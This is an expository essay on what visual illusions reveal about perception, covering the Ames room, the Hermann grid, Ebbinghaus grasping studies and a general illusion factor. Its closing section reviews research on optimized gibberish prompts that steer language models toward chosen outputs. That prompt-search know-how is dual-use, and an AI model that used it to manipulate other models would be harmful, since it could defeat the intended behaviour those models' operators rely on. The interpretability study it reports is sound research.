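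A person standing in the far corner of an Ames room looks much smaller than a person in the near corner. Rogers produced the same effect by pasting pictures of identical twins, at two different sizes, into a photograph of a normal room. The effect shows that people judge size partly by comparing things with their surroundings, but researchers can discover this without a distorted room.

Metamers in colour vision reveal something about the observer, because a mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light even though the two send different light to the eye. An Ames room, by contrast, looks like a normal room because both send the same light to the eye, so the resemblance is a result of optics.

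It also does not apply to an Ames room that people view with both eyes. The two eyes' images then indicate the room's true shape, while perspective still indicates a rectangle. Rogers expected the information from the two eyes to prevail, but it was not enough to override the perspective. An experiment in a normal room could not have shown this, because both kinds of information agree there. The distorted room became informative when it stopped being a perfect imitation, because it then put two sources of information in conflict, as the hollow mask does.

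Rogers also objects more generally to simplified displays. If experimenters remove the information that people normally use, people will inevitably make mistakes, and those mistakes may be weak evidence about perception in ordinary surroundings. A Necker cube is ambiguous because it is an outline, whereas a solid cube hides its back edges, so people rarely doubt its shape. The lines of the Ponzo figure could represent two converging lines on a flat surface or two parallel lines running into the distance, and a drawing without texture or solid objects gives viewers little information to tell which.

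One of Rogers's examples shows how a failure can lead researchers to underestimate an ability. Rogers and Maureen Graham had found that people can see the shape of a three-dimensional surface from motion parallax alone. Motion parallax is the way nearer things shift more than distant ones when the head moves. Irvin Rock and Deborah Wheeler then placed nine glowing discs at three distances in a dark room, and had people view them with one eye while moving their heads 15 cm from side to side. Many did not see the true arrangement. Someone who knew only this result might conclude that people make little use of motion parallax. Rogers attributes the failure to the lack of any continuous surface or ground in the display.

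The same worry applies to feature visualizations, which also differ greatly from the inputs a system normally receives. But a simple display can still be informative. Rogers cites a reviewer's example in which a few moving dots attached to a person's joints are enough for viewers to recognize walking or running, and even to judge age and sex. The important question is whether a display contains the information needed for the task, and Rogers accepts that this is a matter of degree.

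Rogers also approves of some artificial displays. In the Pulfrich effect, a pendulum that swings in a flat plane appears to move in depth when one eye looks through a dark filter. This shows that the visual system takes longer to respond to dimmer images. The display is unusual, but the delay that explains the error is also present in ordinary vision.

### Disputes over what counts as an illusion

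Rogers also objects that "illusion" has no coherent definition, because the usual one, a mismatch between perception and reality, doesn't specify which reality. In Edward Adelson's checker-shadow picture, two squares send the same amount of light to the eye, yet one looks dark and the other light because a shadow seems to fall on the second. Someone who sees the squares as different is wrong about the amount of light, but would be right about the shades of paint on a real board. Gregory also found the term extraordinarily hard to define, and proposed limiting it to systematic differences between what people see and what simple instruments such as rulers and light meters measure.

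*Mishaps, errors, and cognitive experiences* (Zavagno, Daneyko and Actis-Grosso, 2015) explains that how researchers think of illusions depends on their theory of perception. The American psychologist James Gibson held that the light in a natural environment contains the information people need, so they do not have to infer anything. On this view, illusions are mishaps that occur in laboratories and other settings where that information is scarce, and there is little point in studying them for their own sake. Researchers in the tradition of Helmholtz expect errors in natural settings too, because they think images are ambiguous everywhere.

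The Gestalt tradition studies how people organize what they see into wholes. In this view, the Müller-Lyer illusion is a conflict between what people see and what they have learned, because they know only from measurement that the lines are equal. Zavagno (2023) therefore rejects the usual definition of illusions as perceptual errors, but still considers them extremely useful for research.

The psychologist Heiko Hecht raises a different problem, about how researchers find illusions. Perception is full of small errors, but people call one an illusion only when a comparison makes it obvious, for example when they put a ruler against a line. Much larger errors can go unnoticed. When someone drops an object while moving, it continues forward as it falls, yet many people believe that it falls straight down, and to some of them an animation of that impossible path looks more natural than the correct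 one. Famous illusions are therefore a biased sample of perceptual errors, mostly small ones that are easy to expose, and their size is a poor guide to how difficult the underlying problem is for vision. Someone who wants to know where human vision works badly would do better to study errors systematically than to collect striking figures.

In a 2018 editorial about a large compendium of illusions, the vision scientist Oliver Braddick saw nothing to gain by grouping illusions together, though he did not object to studying particular ones. A good theory of the Müller-Lyer illusion would probably not help explain colour contrast, the effect of a surrounding colour on how another colour looks. He preferred to study each effect alongside normal vision of the same kind, such as colour vision or spatial vision.

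Dejan Todorović, who had co-edited the compendium, replied that this argument would rule out almost any broad topic. An explanation of one effect in colour vision may not help explain another, but nobody concludes that colour vision is a useless category. He also argued that comparing different kinds of illusion can suggest shared principles. For instance, the after-effects of looking at a colour, a movement or a face for a long time may all involve neural fatigue and gradual recovery. The general hypothesis that illusions arise from misapplied constancy, of which Gregory's account is an example, would be hard to state without the concept of an illusion.

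Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions*, later defended a narrower definition. As Rogers describes it, a figure is an illusion only if it contains a target and a context, and changing the context alters how people see the unchanged target. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the lines are the target and the fins are the context. Todorović does not count metamers as illusions, because their effect does not depend on context, and classifies the Ames room as at most a near-illusion. Rogers replies that "context" is only a label for an effect that still needs an explanation, and that the length of a line on the page is just one of several possible descriptions of reality.

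Whether Rogers or Todorović is right about the word "illusion" matters little for inferring mechanisms. Colour matching, the most successful case, doesn't count as an illusion for either of them. Still, Todorović's definition picks out figures that are convenient for experiments, because researchers can change the context while keeping the target the same. Rogers is right that such an experiment shows only that the context matters. Further tests have to show why it matters and whether it has the same effect in ordinary scenes.

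### Whether different illusions share a cause

Braddick's doubt about grouping illusions can be partly tested. If one mechanism produces several illusions, and its strength varies from person to person, people who are unusually sensitive to one illusion should tend to be sensitive to the others. Gregory's theory, for example, suggests that people who see a strong Müller-Lyer illusion should also see a strong Ponzo illusion.

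*A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early research suggested a common factor of this kind, but that most recent studies found weak correlations at best. The recent studies suggested that the causes are largely specific to each illusion. Makowski and colleagues suspected that these studies' methods were partly to blame. Many of the studies had few participants or a narrow range of figures, and asked people to report how things looked or to adjust one figure until it seemed to match another.

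Each of 250 people completed 1,340 online trials covering ten illusions, and every trial had a right answer. In the Müller-Lyer trials, one line really was longer than the other, and participants had to say which as quickly as they could without making mistakes. The researchers varied both the true difference in length and the angle of the fins, which could make the answer easier or harder to see. They measured a participant's sensitivity to an illusion by how much a stronger misleading context increased errors, and how that increase depended on the difficulty of the comparison.

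In the statistical model that fitted best, each illusion had its own factor, and all ten were related to one general factor. The loadings show how closely each illusion followed the general factor, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Illusion | What people judge | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical–horizontal | Length | 0.83 |
| Müller-Lyer | Length | 0.76 |
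| Ponzo | Length | 0.65 |
| Ebbinghaus | Size of circles | 0.64 |
| Zöllner | Angle | 0.53 |
| Poggendorff | Alignment | 0.44 |
| Rod and frame | Tilt | 0.42 |
| Simultaneous contrast | Brightness | 0.40 |
| White's illusion | Brightness | 0.35 |
| Delboeuf | Size of circles | 0.19 |

Makowski and colleagues report that the general factor explained 48% of the variance in their data, but the loadings imply that it matters much more for some illusions than for others. Squaring a loading gives the share of an illusion's own factor that the general factor accounts for. This share averages about 31% and ranges from 4% for the Delboeuf illusion to 69% for the vertical–horizontal illusion. Multiplying two loadings gives the model's predicted correlation between two illusions, which is about 0.49 for the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions but only about 0.07 for White's illusion and the Delboeuf illusion.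 The Delboeuf illusion's low loading may be partly a measurement problem, because the model of errors fitted that illusion poorly.

The moderate correlation between the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions fits Gregory's theory, but other results fit it less well. In an exploratory analysis that did not assume a general factor, these two illusions grouped with the vertical–horizontal and rod-and-frame illusions. The Poggendorff illusion, which Gregory also attributed to perspective, remained separate. A mechanism that scales size according to perspective would not obviously produce this grouping.

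The general factor may also have little to do with illusions. The experiment had no comparison task without misleading contexts, and Makowski and colleagues acknowledge that differences in general perceptual or cognitive skill could explain the result. Someone who is good at comparing lengths, or who takes more care, may make fewer errors with every figure. Participants also used their own screens, and those whose screens had more pixels were less sensitive to the two brightness illusions. Differences in equipment could therefore make some illusions appear related.

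Weak correlations between illusions do not rule out a common mechanism either. A mechanism that works in nearly the same way in everyone could cause several illusions without producing any correlation between them, because the remaining differences between people would come from other sources. Unreliable measurement also weakens correlations. If two sensitivities have a true correlation of 0.6, but half the variation in each set of scores is random error, the observed correlation will be only about 0.3. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure each illusion reliably, test the same people on matching tasks without the illusion, and see whether changing the supposed common mechanism changes all the illusions attributed to it.

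## When one failure fits several mechanisms: the Hermann grid and the Ebbinghaus illusion

The Hermann grid is a pattern of white lines that cross at right angles on a black background. Faint dark smudges appear where the lines cross, except at the crossing a person looks at directly. For decades textbooks attributed the smudges to a type of nerve cell in the eye, and researchers used the illusion in living people to estimate the size of the area each cell responds to. Later research found that slightly bending the lines removes the smudges, although the cells should respond just as before.

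Researchers have used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which circles around a disc change its apparent size, as evidence that the brain uses separate systems to see objects and to act on them. That claim is still disputed, partly because the size of the illusion depends on how it is measured.

### Baumgartner's retinal explanation

The German physiologist Ludimar Hermann described the smudges in 1870, after noticing them in a physics book with figures arranged in rows and columns. The classical explanation, according to the Illusions Index's *Hermann Grid*, came from Baumgartner in 1960. It relies on retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Each one responds to light in a small region of the retina, called its receptive field. In 1953 Kuffler shone pinpoints of light on cats' retinas while recording from single cells, and found that a receptive field consists of a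 central disc and a surrounding ring with opposite effects. Light on the centre makes an ON-centre cell fire faster, and light on the surround inhibits it. An OFF-centre cell does the reverse.

Suppose the centre of an ON-centre cell's field is as wide as a white line. When the field is centred on a crossing, its surround covers four bright patches, one from each arm. When it is centred on a line between two crossings, the surround covers only two. If light on the centre adds 10 to the cell's response and each bright patch in the surround subtracts 1 (invented numbers), the response is 6 at the crossing and 8 between crossings. If the brain treats a weaker response as less light, the crossing will look darker.

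The theory also explains why the smudge disappears at the crossing a person looks at. Receptive fields in the fovea, the centre of the retina, are small enough to fit inside the crossing. OFF-centre cells can explain why black lines on a white background produce light smudges. According to Bach's *Hermann Grid*, Baumgartner also measured the difference in firing rates between cells at crossings and cells between them. This gave the theory direct physiological support, but it did not show that the difference causes the smudges.

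### Using the illusion to measure receptive fields

If Baumgartner was right, the smudges should be strongest when the lines are as wide as the receptive field centres. Researchers could then find the size of the centres by varying the line width. The title of Baumgartner's paper describes this goal, measuring receptive fields in the human retina indirectly.

*The Hermann Grid Illusion* (Spillmann, 1994) reviews estimates of field size. In the fovea, the estimated centres were 4 to 5 arcminutes across (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), and the whole fields were 18 arcminutes across. The centres grew to 1.7 degrees at 15 degrees from the fovea and doubled to 3.4 degrees at 60. Recordings from monkeys' retinas showed the same doubling.

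The agreement with monkeys is encouraging, but receptive fields in the visual cortex also get larger away from the fovea, so a cortical cause could produce a similar trend. The experiments directly measured only the line width that gave the strongest smudges. Researchers had to assume that Baumgartner's explanation was correct to interpret that width as the size of a retinal cell's centre.

*Global Factors in the Hermann Grid Illusion* (1984) had already concluded that a purely local model could not fully explain the effect. Spillmann still considered inhibition in the retina, or at the next relay on the way to the cortex, the most plausible cause. But he noted that the illusion weakens when the grid is diagonal, which suggests that cells sensitive to orientation contribute. The theory also didn't explain why spots appear in a grid of hollow squares, or why they disappear when extra bars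 cross the grid.

### Grids that should have kept their smudges

In his 2001 talk *Transients in the retina*, Geier reported that the smudges vanished when he interrupted the lines or arranged them in a honeycomb. These grids are imperfect tests because gaps and different angles can also change how much light falls on the surround. In 2004 Geier and two colleagues presented a cleaner test, which Bach describes in *Grid Illusions, curved, Hermann Grid*. They replaced the straight lines with sine waves that still crossed at right angles. The smudges disappeared even when the waves were less than a tenth as high as they were long, and measurements with 29 people supported the result.

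A circular surround responds to how much light falls at each distance from its centre, regardless of direction, so gently curving the four arms of a crossing moves light around the ring without changing its total effect. In *Stopping the Hermann grid illusion by sine distortion*, Geier argues that under Baumgartner's hypothesis, extra inhibition at the crossings is enough to produce the smudges, so the hypothesis predicts smudges on the wavy grid too. Right angles at the crossings matter for this argument. Bach corrected his online demonstration in 2025, after Geier pointed out that its lines did not cross exactly at right angles.

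The smudges fade gradually as the grid's lines are bent. Hamburger, Baier and Spillmann (2012), in *The Tilted Hermann Grid Illusion*, found that they survive some tilt and curvature. This does little to support the retinal explanation, which doesn't explain why the smudges would fade at all when the inhibition stays the same.

Schiller and Carvey (2005), in *The Hermann grid illusion revisited*, tested the theory by changing the grid. Some changes weakened or removed the smudges even though they should have made no difference to the ganglion cells. Others should have changed the cells' responses but did not remove the smudges. One example on *The Neural Control of Vision*, an MIT site from Schiller's laboratory, increases the inhibition that the theory assumes at the crossings, yet the smudges get no stronger.

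They also objected that receptive fields are not laid out as Baumgartner assumed. The retina's midget and parasol ganglion cells have receptive fields of very different sizes, and the proportions of the two cell types vary from place to place. The MIT site also lists the light smudges on a reversed grid as evidence against a theory based on ON-centre cells, but adding OFF-centre cells to the theory explains them. The wavy grid is harder to explain because the theory predicts that both ON-centre and OFF-centre cells respond the same way whether the lines are straight or curved.

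### An unconfirmed cortical explanation

Schiller and Carvey proposed that the smudges arise in the primary visual cortex, from neurons called S1 simple cells. These cells have elongated receptive fields and respond best to edges or lines at a particular orientation. On a white grid, the smudges come from OFF cells, which signal darkness. According to the MIT site, some OFF cells respond weakly to the edges of the black squares even though their fields are centred in the white area. The combined response of cells with different preferred orientations is greater at the crossings than along the lines between them, so the crossings look darker. Bending the lines should weaken the effect because the edges no longer fit the cells' straight fields as well.

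This explanation fits the wavy grid better, but no one has confirmed it. Schiller and Carvey say that it accounts for many of the facts in their paper, but that is weaker evidence than a successful test of new predictions or a recording that links the cells to the smudges. *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid* (2021) notes that experiments with distorted grids suggest a stage beyond the retina, but that no direct recordings from neurons are known to support this.

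Other explanations remain possible. *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle* (2021) presents a model that suppresses redundant signals and predicts both the smudges on a straight grid and their absence on a corrugated one. *Die Hermann-Gitter-Täuschung* (Bach, 2009) favours work in which an artificial neural network trained to judge the lightness of surfaces under different illumination showed the Hermann illusion without being trained on it. This result could explain why a visual system would make the error, but it doesn't identify the cells responsible in people.

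### What the smudges could and could not show

The mistake was to treat a successful prediction as strong evidence without asking whether other theories made the same prediction. A likelihood ratio makes this precise. It divides the probability of an observation under one theory by its probability under another. Suppose the retinal and cortical theories assign these probabilities, which are illustrative and not estimates from data:

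| Observation | Probability under the retinal theory | Probability under the cortical theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smudges on a straight grid | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 in favour of the retinal theory |
| No smudges on a wavy grid | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 in favour of the cortical theory |

If someone considers only these two theories and starts out thinking them equally likely, seeing the smudges should raise their probability for the retinal theory only from 50% to about 51%, even though the theory predicts the smudges. Seeing the wavy grid as well should lower that probability to about 6%.

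Someone might reasonably start out strongly favouring the retinal theory, because recordings had already shown that centre-surround cells exist. If they initially think it ten times as likely as the cortical theory, both observations together reduce its probability to about 40%. The wavy grid is strong evidence, but how far it should change someone's mind also depends on what else they know.

Showing the straight grid to thousands more people would hardly help decide between the two theories, because once a few people have seen the smudges, both predict that most others will too. A new experiment has to use a figure for which the theories make different predictions. The probability of 0.05 in the second row allows for a failed assumption, such as a grid whose lines do not cross at exactly the right angle.

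The ratio of 16 compares only these two theories. If the absence of smudges on a wavy grid also has a probability of 0.80 under the decorrelation model, that result does not distinguish the model from the cortical theory. Refuting Baumgartner's explanation therefore did not establish Schiller and Carvey's. The relabelling experiment with image classifiers is similarly limited because its result fits both superposition and fragile patterns in the data.

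### A measurement of the wrong effect

A measurement may also respond to something other than the illusion. Many researchers measured the Hermann illusion with the cancellation technique, which places a small bright disc on a crossing and lowers its brightness until the observer can no longer see it. They assumed that the disc's extra light then exactly cancelled the smudge's apparent darkness.

Howe and Livingstone tested this assumption with four observers in *The Use of the Cancellation Technique to Quantify the Hermann Grid Illusion* (2007). The observers could detect a disc on a plain grey background when it was 4–9% brighter than its surroundings, but it had to be significantly brighter on the crossings of a Hermann grid. When the researchers bent the grid's lines into waves or knots, none of the observers saw smudges, but the brightness they needed to detect the disc did not fall significantly.

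The study had only four observers, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the grids had the same effect. But when the researchers removed the lines and left only nine grey squares, the disc was still much harder to see than on a plain background. Howe and Livingstone concluded that the technique had measured a separate effect, called blanking, in which discs on a grid become hard to see. They attributed it mainly to the high contrast between the grey areas and the black background, since people need a larger change to notice a difference when contrast is already high.

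Studies that used the technique may therefore have measured accurately and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the smudges. Rogers was concerned about displays that lack the information people normally use, but here the response was misleading even when the display was suitable.

### The Ebbinghaus illusion and two visual systems

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller when surrounded by large circles than by small ones. The illusion became important to Melvyn Goodale and David Milner's 1992 theory that one pathway in the brain, the ventral stream, serves recognition and conscious perception, while another, the dorsal stream, guides actions. Their evidence came from people with brain damage. Some could grasp objects accurately but not perceive their shape, and others had the opposite problem.

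If the theory also holds for healthy people, an illusion might distort what they see without distorting how they reach. Researchers can test this because people spread their finger and thumb before touching an object. The widest opening during the reach increases steadily with the object's size, so it indicates what size the brain is using to control the hand.

In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale showed 14 people two Ebbinghaus figures side by side, with real discs in the middle. *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2022) recounts that participants picked up the disc on one side if the two looked the same size and the disc on the other side if they looked different. Their choices followed the illusion, but their grip stayed closer to the discs' real sizes. The illusion changed perceived size by 2.5 mm and grip by 1.6 mm. Aglioti and colleagues took the difference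 as evidence that perception and action use separate estimates of size. Because the illusion also affected grip, their argument depended on a difference of only 0.9 mm between the two measurements.

### Matching the tasks

Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues (2000), in *Grasping Visual Illusions*, objected that the two tasks were different. Participants judged size by comparing two discs directly, one that looked too large and one that looked too small, but they grasped only one disc at a time. Comparing the tasks is fair only if the illusion in a direct comparison of the discs equals the sum of the effects in the two separate figures.

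The team tested this with 18 people and found that the effect in a direct comparison was about 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects. Dividing the original 2.5 mm effect by 1.5 gives about 1.7 mm, close to the 1.6 mm effect for grasping. The mismatch between the tasks could therefore explain nearly all of the original difference without assuming separate visual systems.

In another experiment, 26 people saw one figure at a time and either grasped its disc or adjusted a separate circle until it looked the same size as the disc. The illusion affected both responses equally. People with a larger perceptual effect tended to show a larger effect on grip, with a correlation of 0.34. The researchers calculated that the correlation should be 0.32 if the perceptual and grip effects are the same illusion and the hand only adds random variation.

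Even well-matched tasks can use different scales. In manual estimation, people show the size of a disc by holding their finger and thumb apart without reaching for it. In a 1998 study by Haffenden and Goodale, this gap grew by about 1.6 mm for every real millimetre. An illusion of 1 mm should therefore change it by about 1.6 mm as well. To put all responses on the same scale, researchers divide the raw effect by the response's slope:

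corrected illusion = raw change in response / change in response per millimetre of real size

### The four-laboratory replication

Defenders of separate systems had another explanation for the effect on grip. People may avoid the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles. In the usual figure, the small circles are too close to the disc for the fingers to fit in the gap, so people might open their hand wide enough to go around the whole figure. The large circles leave a gap wide enough for the fingers. The grip would then change in the same direction as the illusion but for a different reason.

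Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested this with 144 participants, 36 in each of four laboratories. They registered their methods and predictions before collecting any data. Besides the two usual figures, they used small circles with a wide gap and large circles with a narrow gap. Special glasses blocked the participants' view as soon as the hand started to move. The average widest grip was:

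| Circles around the disc | Gap between disc and circles | Widest grip |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3–5 mm | 69.12 mm |
| Small | 11–13 mm | 68.53 mm |
| Large | 3–5 mm | 68.03 mm |
| Large | 11–13 mm | 67.97 mm |

If people were avoiding obstacles, they should have opened their hand wider for large circles with a narrow gap than for small circles with a wide gap. Instead, they opened it 0.50 mm wider for the small circles. Hand opening differed by 1.15 mm, or about 0.47 standard deviations, between the two usual figures. This was smaller than the average of 1.38 mm, or 0.73 standard deviations, in six earlier studies, but the larger sample made it clear that the effect was real.

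After correction for the slopes, the usual figures affected grip and ordinary size judgements almost equally. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the effect sizes each theory allows, and it favoured equal effects over no effect on grip by more than 1,000 to 1. That comparison tests only the strong claim that grasping is immune to illusions. A weaker version of the theory allows a reduced effect on grip, but the close match between the corrected effects is evidence against that too.

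Kopiske and colleagues then chose discs that looked nearly equal inside their circles but differed in real size by 3.9% on average. After correction, the grip differed by only 1.0%, about the same as the remaining difference in perceived size. Grip therefore seemed to depend on perceived size rather than real size. The correlations between the illusion's effects on grip and perception were less decisive, since only five of nine were significantly above zero, but the grip measurements were too noisy for strong correlations.

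### One figure or two

Whitwell and Goodale replied that the study had used the wrong display. According to *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2017), they accepted that a single figure affects grip about as much as perception, and that obstacles do not explain this. But they argued that a proper test must show two figures at once. They preferred Haffenden and Goodale's 1998 study, in which people saw two figures but grasped or manually estimated only one disc. This design avoided the mismatch that Franz and colleagues had found, and even after correction, the illusion affected manual estimates much more than grip.

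In their response, Kopiske and colleagues pointed out that Goodale's group had itself used single figures in 2001 to argue that grasping resists the illusion. They also noted that in the 1998 data, the corrected effect on manual estimates was about 4.7 mm, whereas a standard size-matching task gave only 2.4 mm. Because that task required a direct comparison, the appropriate figure might be as low as 1.6 mm. The two measures of perception therefore differed from each other more than the standard one differed from grip, which a theory that divides perception from action does not explain.

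The 2022 study by Whitwell and colleagues again found a difference between perception and action. They recruited 24 people, showed them two figures at once, and tracked their eyes and hands. The main tests appear to cover 19 participants. The discs had to differ in size by 2.6 mm on average to look equal. The illusion had a similar effect on manual estimates, but no significant effect on grip. The difference between manual estimates and grip remained significant after the researchers corrected for the slopes.

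They also used eye movements to test whether the illusion is stronger in size judgments because people look back and forth between the figures when judging size but concentrate on one disc when grasping. Before moving their hand, participants instead switched between the two sides less often for manual estimates than for grasping, and looked more at the disc they had chosen. Where people looked therefore can't easily explain why the illusion affected their estimates more. But people can attend to things they are not looking at, so the result doesn't completely rule out a difference in attention.

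Whitwell and colleagues argue that comparing objects across a scene is a central function of perception, and that a single figure removes much of what there is to compare. This is a reason to expect a larger difference with two figures, but it doesn't explain why single figures affect the hand and the eye equally. Their study was much smaller than the four-laboratory replication, and each participant completed only 24 trials per task, so the non-significant effect on grip does not show that the effect is zero. The significant difference between the two responses still needs an explanation.

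That explanation could be separate visual systems for perception and action, or something specific to manual estimation. Holding up two fingers to show a size is an unusual task, and the 1998 results suggest that these estimates do not always agree with other perceptual judgements. A more decisive experiment would show the same large group of people both single and paired figures, and measure grip, manual estimates and ordinary size matching for one disc at a time. If the illusion affected both perceptual measures equally and grip much less, that would be good evidence for separate systems. If only the manual estimates differed from the other two measures, the apparent division between perception and action would be due to how people reported size.

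## Do language models process optimized text as they process ordinary text?

A language model can respond to an optimized string of word fragments almost exactly as it responds to a clear question. If both inputs go through the same internal steps, optimized text could help researchers learn how the model processes ordinary prose. But the optimized text may produce the same answer through steps that ordinary prose never triggers, a doubt that Geirhos and colleagues raised about images. The most detailed experiments on this question date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now old and small, though a few studies from 2025 and 2026 have revisited it.

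### Why optimized text looks like gibberish

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts with the same effect as readable ones. They used the same kind of search that later produced the "Bee Squeak Dickie" string, here with 100 responses from the chat model Vicuna. The search minimizes the mismatch between a readable prompt p* and its replacement p, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

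d(p*, p) = average of [ log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p) ]

where the average is over responses r to the readable prompt, and P(r | p) is the probability that the model gives response r after prompt p. The divergence is zero if the two prompts make every response equally likely.

For "Describe the star formation process", the search returned a string that ends in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same responses and asked to guess the prompt, produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical response is about 80 times less likely after the gibberish than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's guess. These factors build up over all the tokens in a response. The measure depends on the exact wording of the responses, so a clear paraphrase can have a high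 divergence even if it leads to an equally good answer.

This objective does not favour readable text, and only a tiny fraction of possible strings are readable, so the search will almost always end on an unreadable one. The strangest characters do not seem necessary, since the match was about as good after the researchers removed every token that did not occur in a collection of English text, which was nearly half of the vocabulary.

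In a 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues found that optimized prompts also contain more tokens that are rare in the training data. They suggest that these tokens may give the search a stronger signal because training has adjusted the model less for them.

An optimized prompt steers the model so well because the search kept only what worked, but the effect depends on the exact string. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that would make Vicuna and LLaMA 2 chat models produce a chosen sentence. With the smaller Vicuna model, the search succeeded for 91% of sentences of up to 10 tokens, but for fewer than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens. It almost never succeeded when the target was a random string. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail.

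Some of the apparent nonsense is meaningful. Optimized prompts that produced sentences from Wikipedia often contained tokens such as "wiki", although the sentences themselves never did. Optimized prompts can also work on other models. When Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts optimized on Vicuna to other models, GPT-4 gave its top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's responses, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. A quirk of Vicuna alone could not explain this. However, the searches started from readable guesses by GPT-4, and useful phrases such as "aerate soil" sometimes survived, so the other models may have been responding to the readable words that remained.

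### Evidence for a separate pathway

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared what happens inside a model when readable and optimized prompts ask for the same fact. They tested OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b on tasks such as naming the continent a place belongs to. For that task, a readable prompt put the place's name before "belongs to the continent of", while an optimized one put it before "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".

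They also tested continuous prompts. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A continuous prompt has no tokens, only vectors that the search can adjust freely. The larger model answered correctly 28.8% of the time with readable prompts, 46.1% with optimized tokens and 58.0% with continuous prompts.

To compare the internal processing, the researchers recorded which units in the MLP layers each prompt activated. They measured the overlap between two sets of units, A and B, with what is known as the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

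J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one prompt activates units 1 to 4 and another activates units 3 to 6, they share two units out of six, so the overlap index is 0.33. Average overlaps ranged from 0.33 to 0.66 between prompts of the same kind and from 0.13 to 0.26 between prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could also use the activations in any layer to identify a prompt's kind, even on tasks it had not seen in training. Kervadec and colleagues proposed that the models had accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

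Neither result requires a separate pathway. A classifier could probably also distinguish recipes from legal contracts by their activations, but few people would conclude that the model has a special pathway for recipes. The low overlap may partly reflect the different words in the prompts. Among prompts of the same kind, those with more similar input vectors activated more similar sets of units, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.89. The experiment had no readable prompts that differed from the standard ones as much as the gibberish did.

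The link between shared activations and shared answers is better evidence. In OPT-1.3b, when two readable prompts activated more of the same units, the model also gave the same answer to both more often, with a correlation of 0.60. When a readable prompt was paired with optimized tokens, the correlation was only 0.13. The model could therefore give the same answer to both kinds of prompt without more overlap than usual in the units they activated, as one would expect if it processed them differently.

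Kervadec and colleagues also looked for words that strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. These were mostly ordinary words for readable prompts, and mostly symbols and fragments of code for continuous prompts. The result for optimized tokens is much less certain, because only four units in each model met the researchers' criteria. In the larger model, those four also responded to many ordinary words.

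Cherepanova and Zou reported a similar separation in LLaMA 2. They took the last layer's activations at the final token of each prompt and plotted them in two dimensions using UMAP, which places similar activations close together. Optimized, readable and random prompts formed separate clusters. The gap between optimized and random prompts suggests that the optimized gibberish has some structure. Its tokens were also easier to predict from the preceding token than those in random strings, though harder than those in ordinary language. The gap between optimized and readable prompts is harder to interpret, because the readable prompts all consisted of "Repeat this sentence:" and the target sentence. This shared template could be enough to make them cluster together.

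### Evidence that ordinary text behaves in a similar way

A year after proposing the distinct pathway, the same three researchers and a colleague gave a less exotic explanation. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, argued that optimized prompts work because of general habits that models also show with ordinary text. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

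| | Kervadec and colleagues | Rakotonirina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b | Pythia-6.9B, with the main tests repeated on five others |
| Task | Retrieve a fact | Reproduce a continuation of about eight tokens |
| Optimized prompt | Five tokens or vectors, used for many questions | Ten tokens, used for one continuation |
| Readable prompt | Short paraphrases written or checked by people | Passages from Wikipedia, about 39 tokens long |
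| Main measurement | Activations inside the model | Changes in the output after changes to the prompt |

Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens from each optimized prompt one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the model still gave exactly the same continuation. This shortened 73% of the 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code or unusual characters, compared with about a quarter of those that remained. Some of the gibberish is therefore there only because the search had to fill ten token positions.

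The last token of an optimized prompt could almost never be deleted without changing the continuation. One optimized prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the optimized prompts never occurred in the training data. But the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was typically about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

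The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Some tokens had hundreds of substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, usually ones unrelated in meaning. Others had only a few, which tended to be related, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Sometimes a replacement changed the continuation in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto", for example, changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. This suggests that the model was partly combining the meanings of individual tokens, though the researchers could measure this only in the 3% of cases where a single word of the continuation changed.

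These changes affected ordinary text in much the same way. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in a Wikipedia passage without changing the continuation. In one passage, which ended "additional funding, a third", the deletable words included "the Government for", and the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". The last token was again the most important, and many unrelated tokens could substitute for some of the others. Shuffling the tokens ruined the continuation for both kinds of prompt, even when the last token stayed in place.

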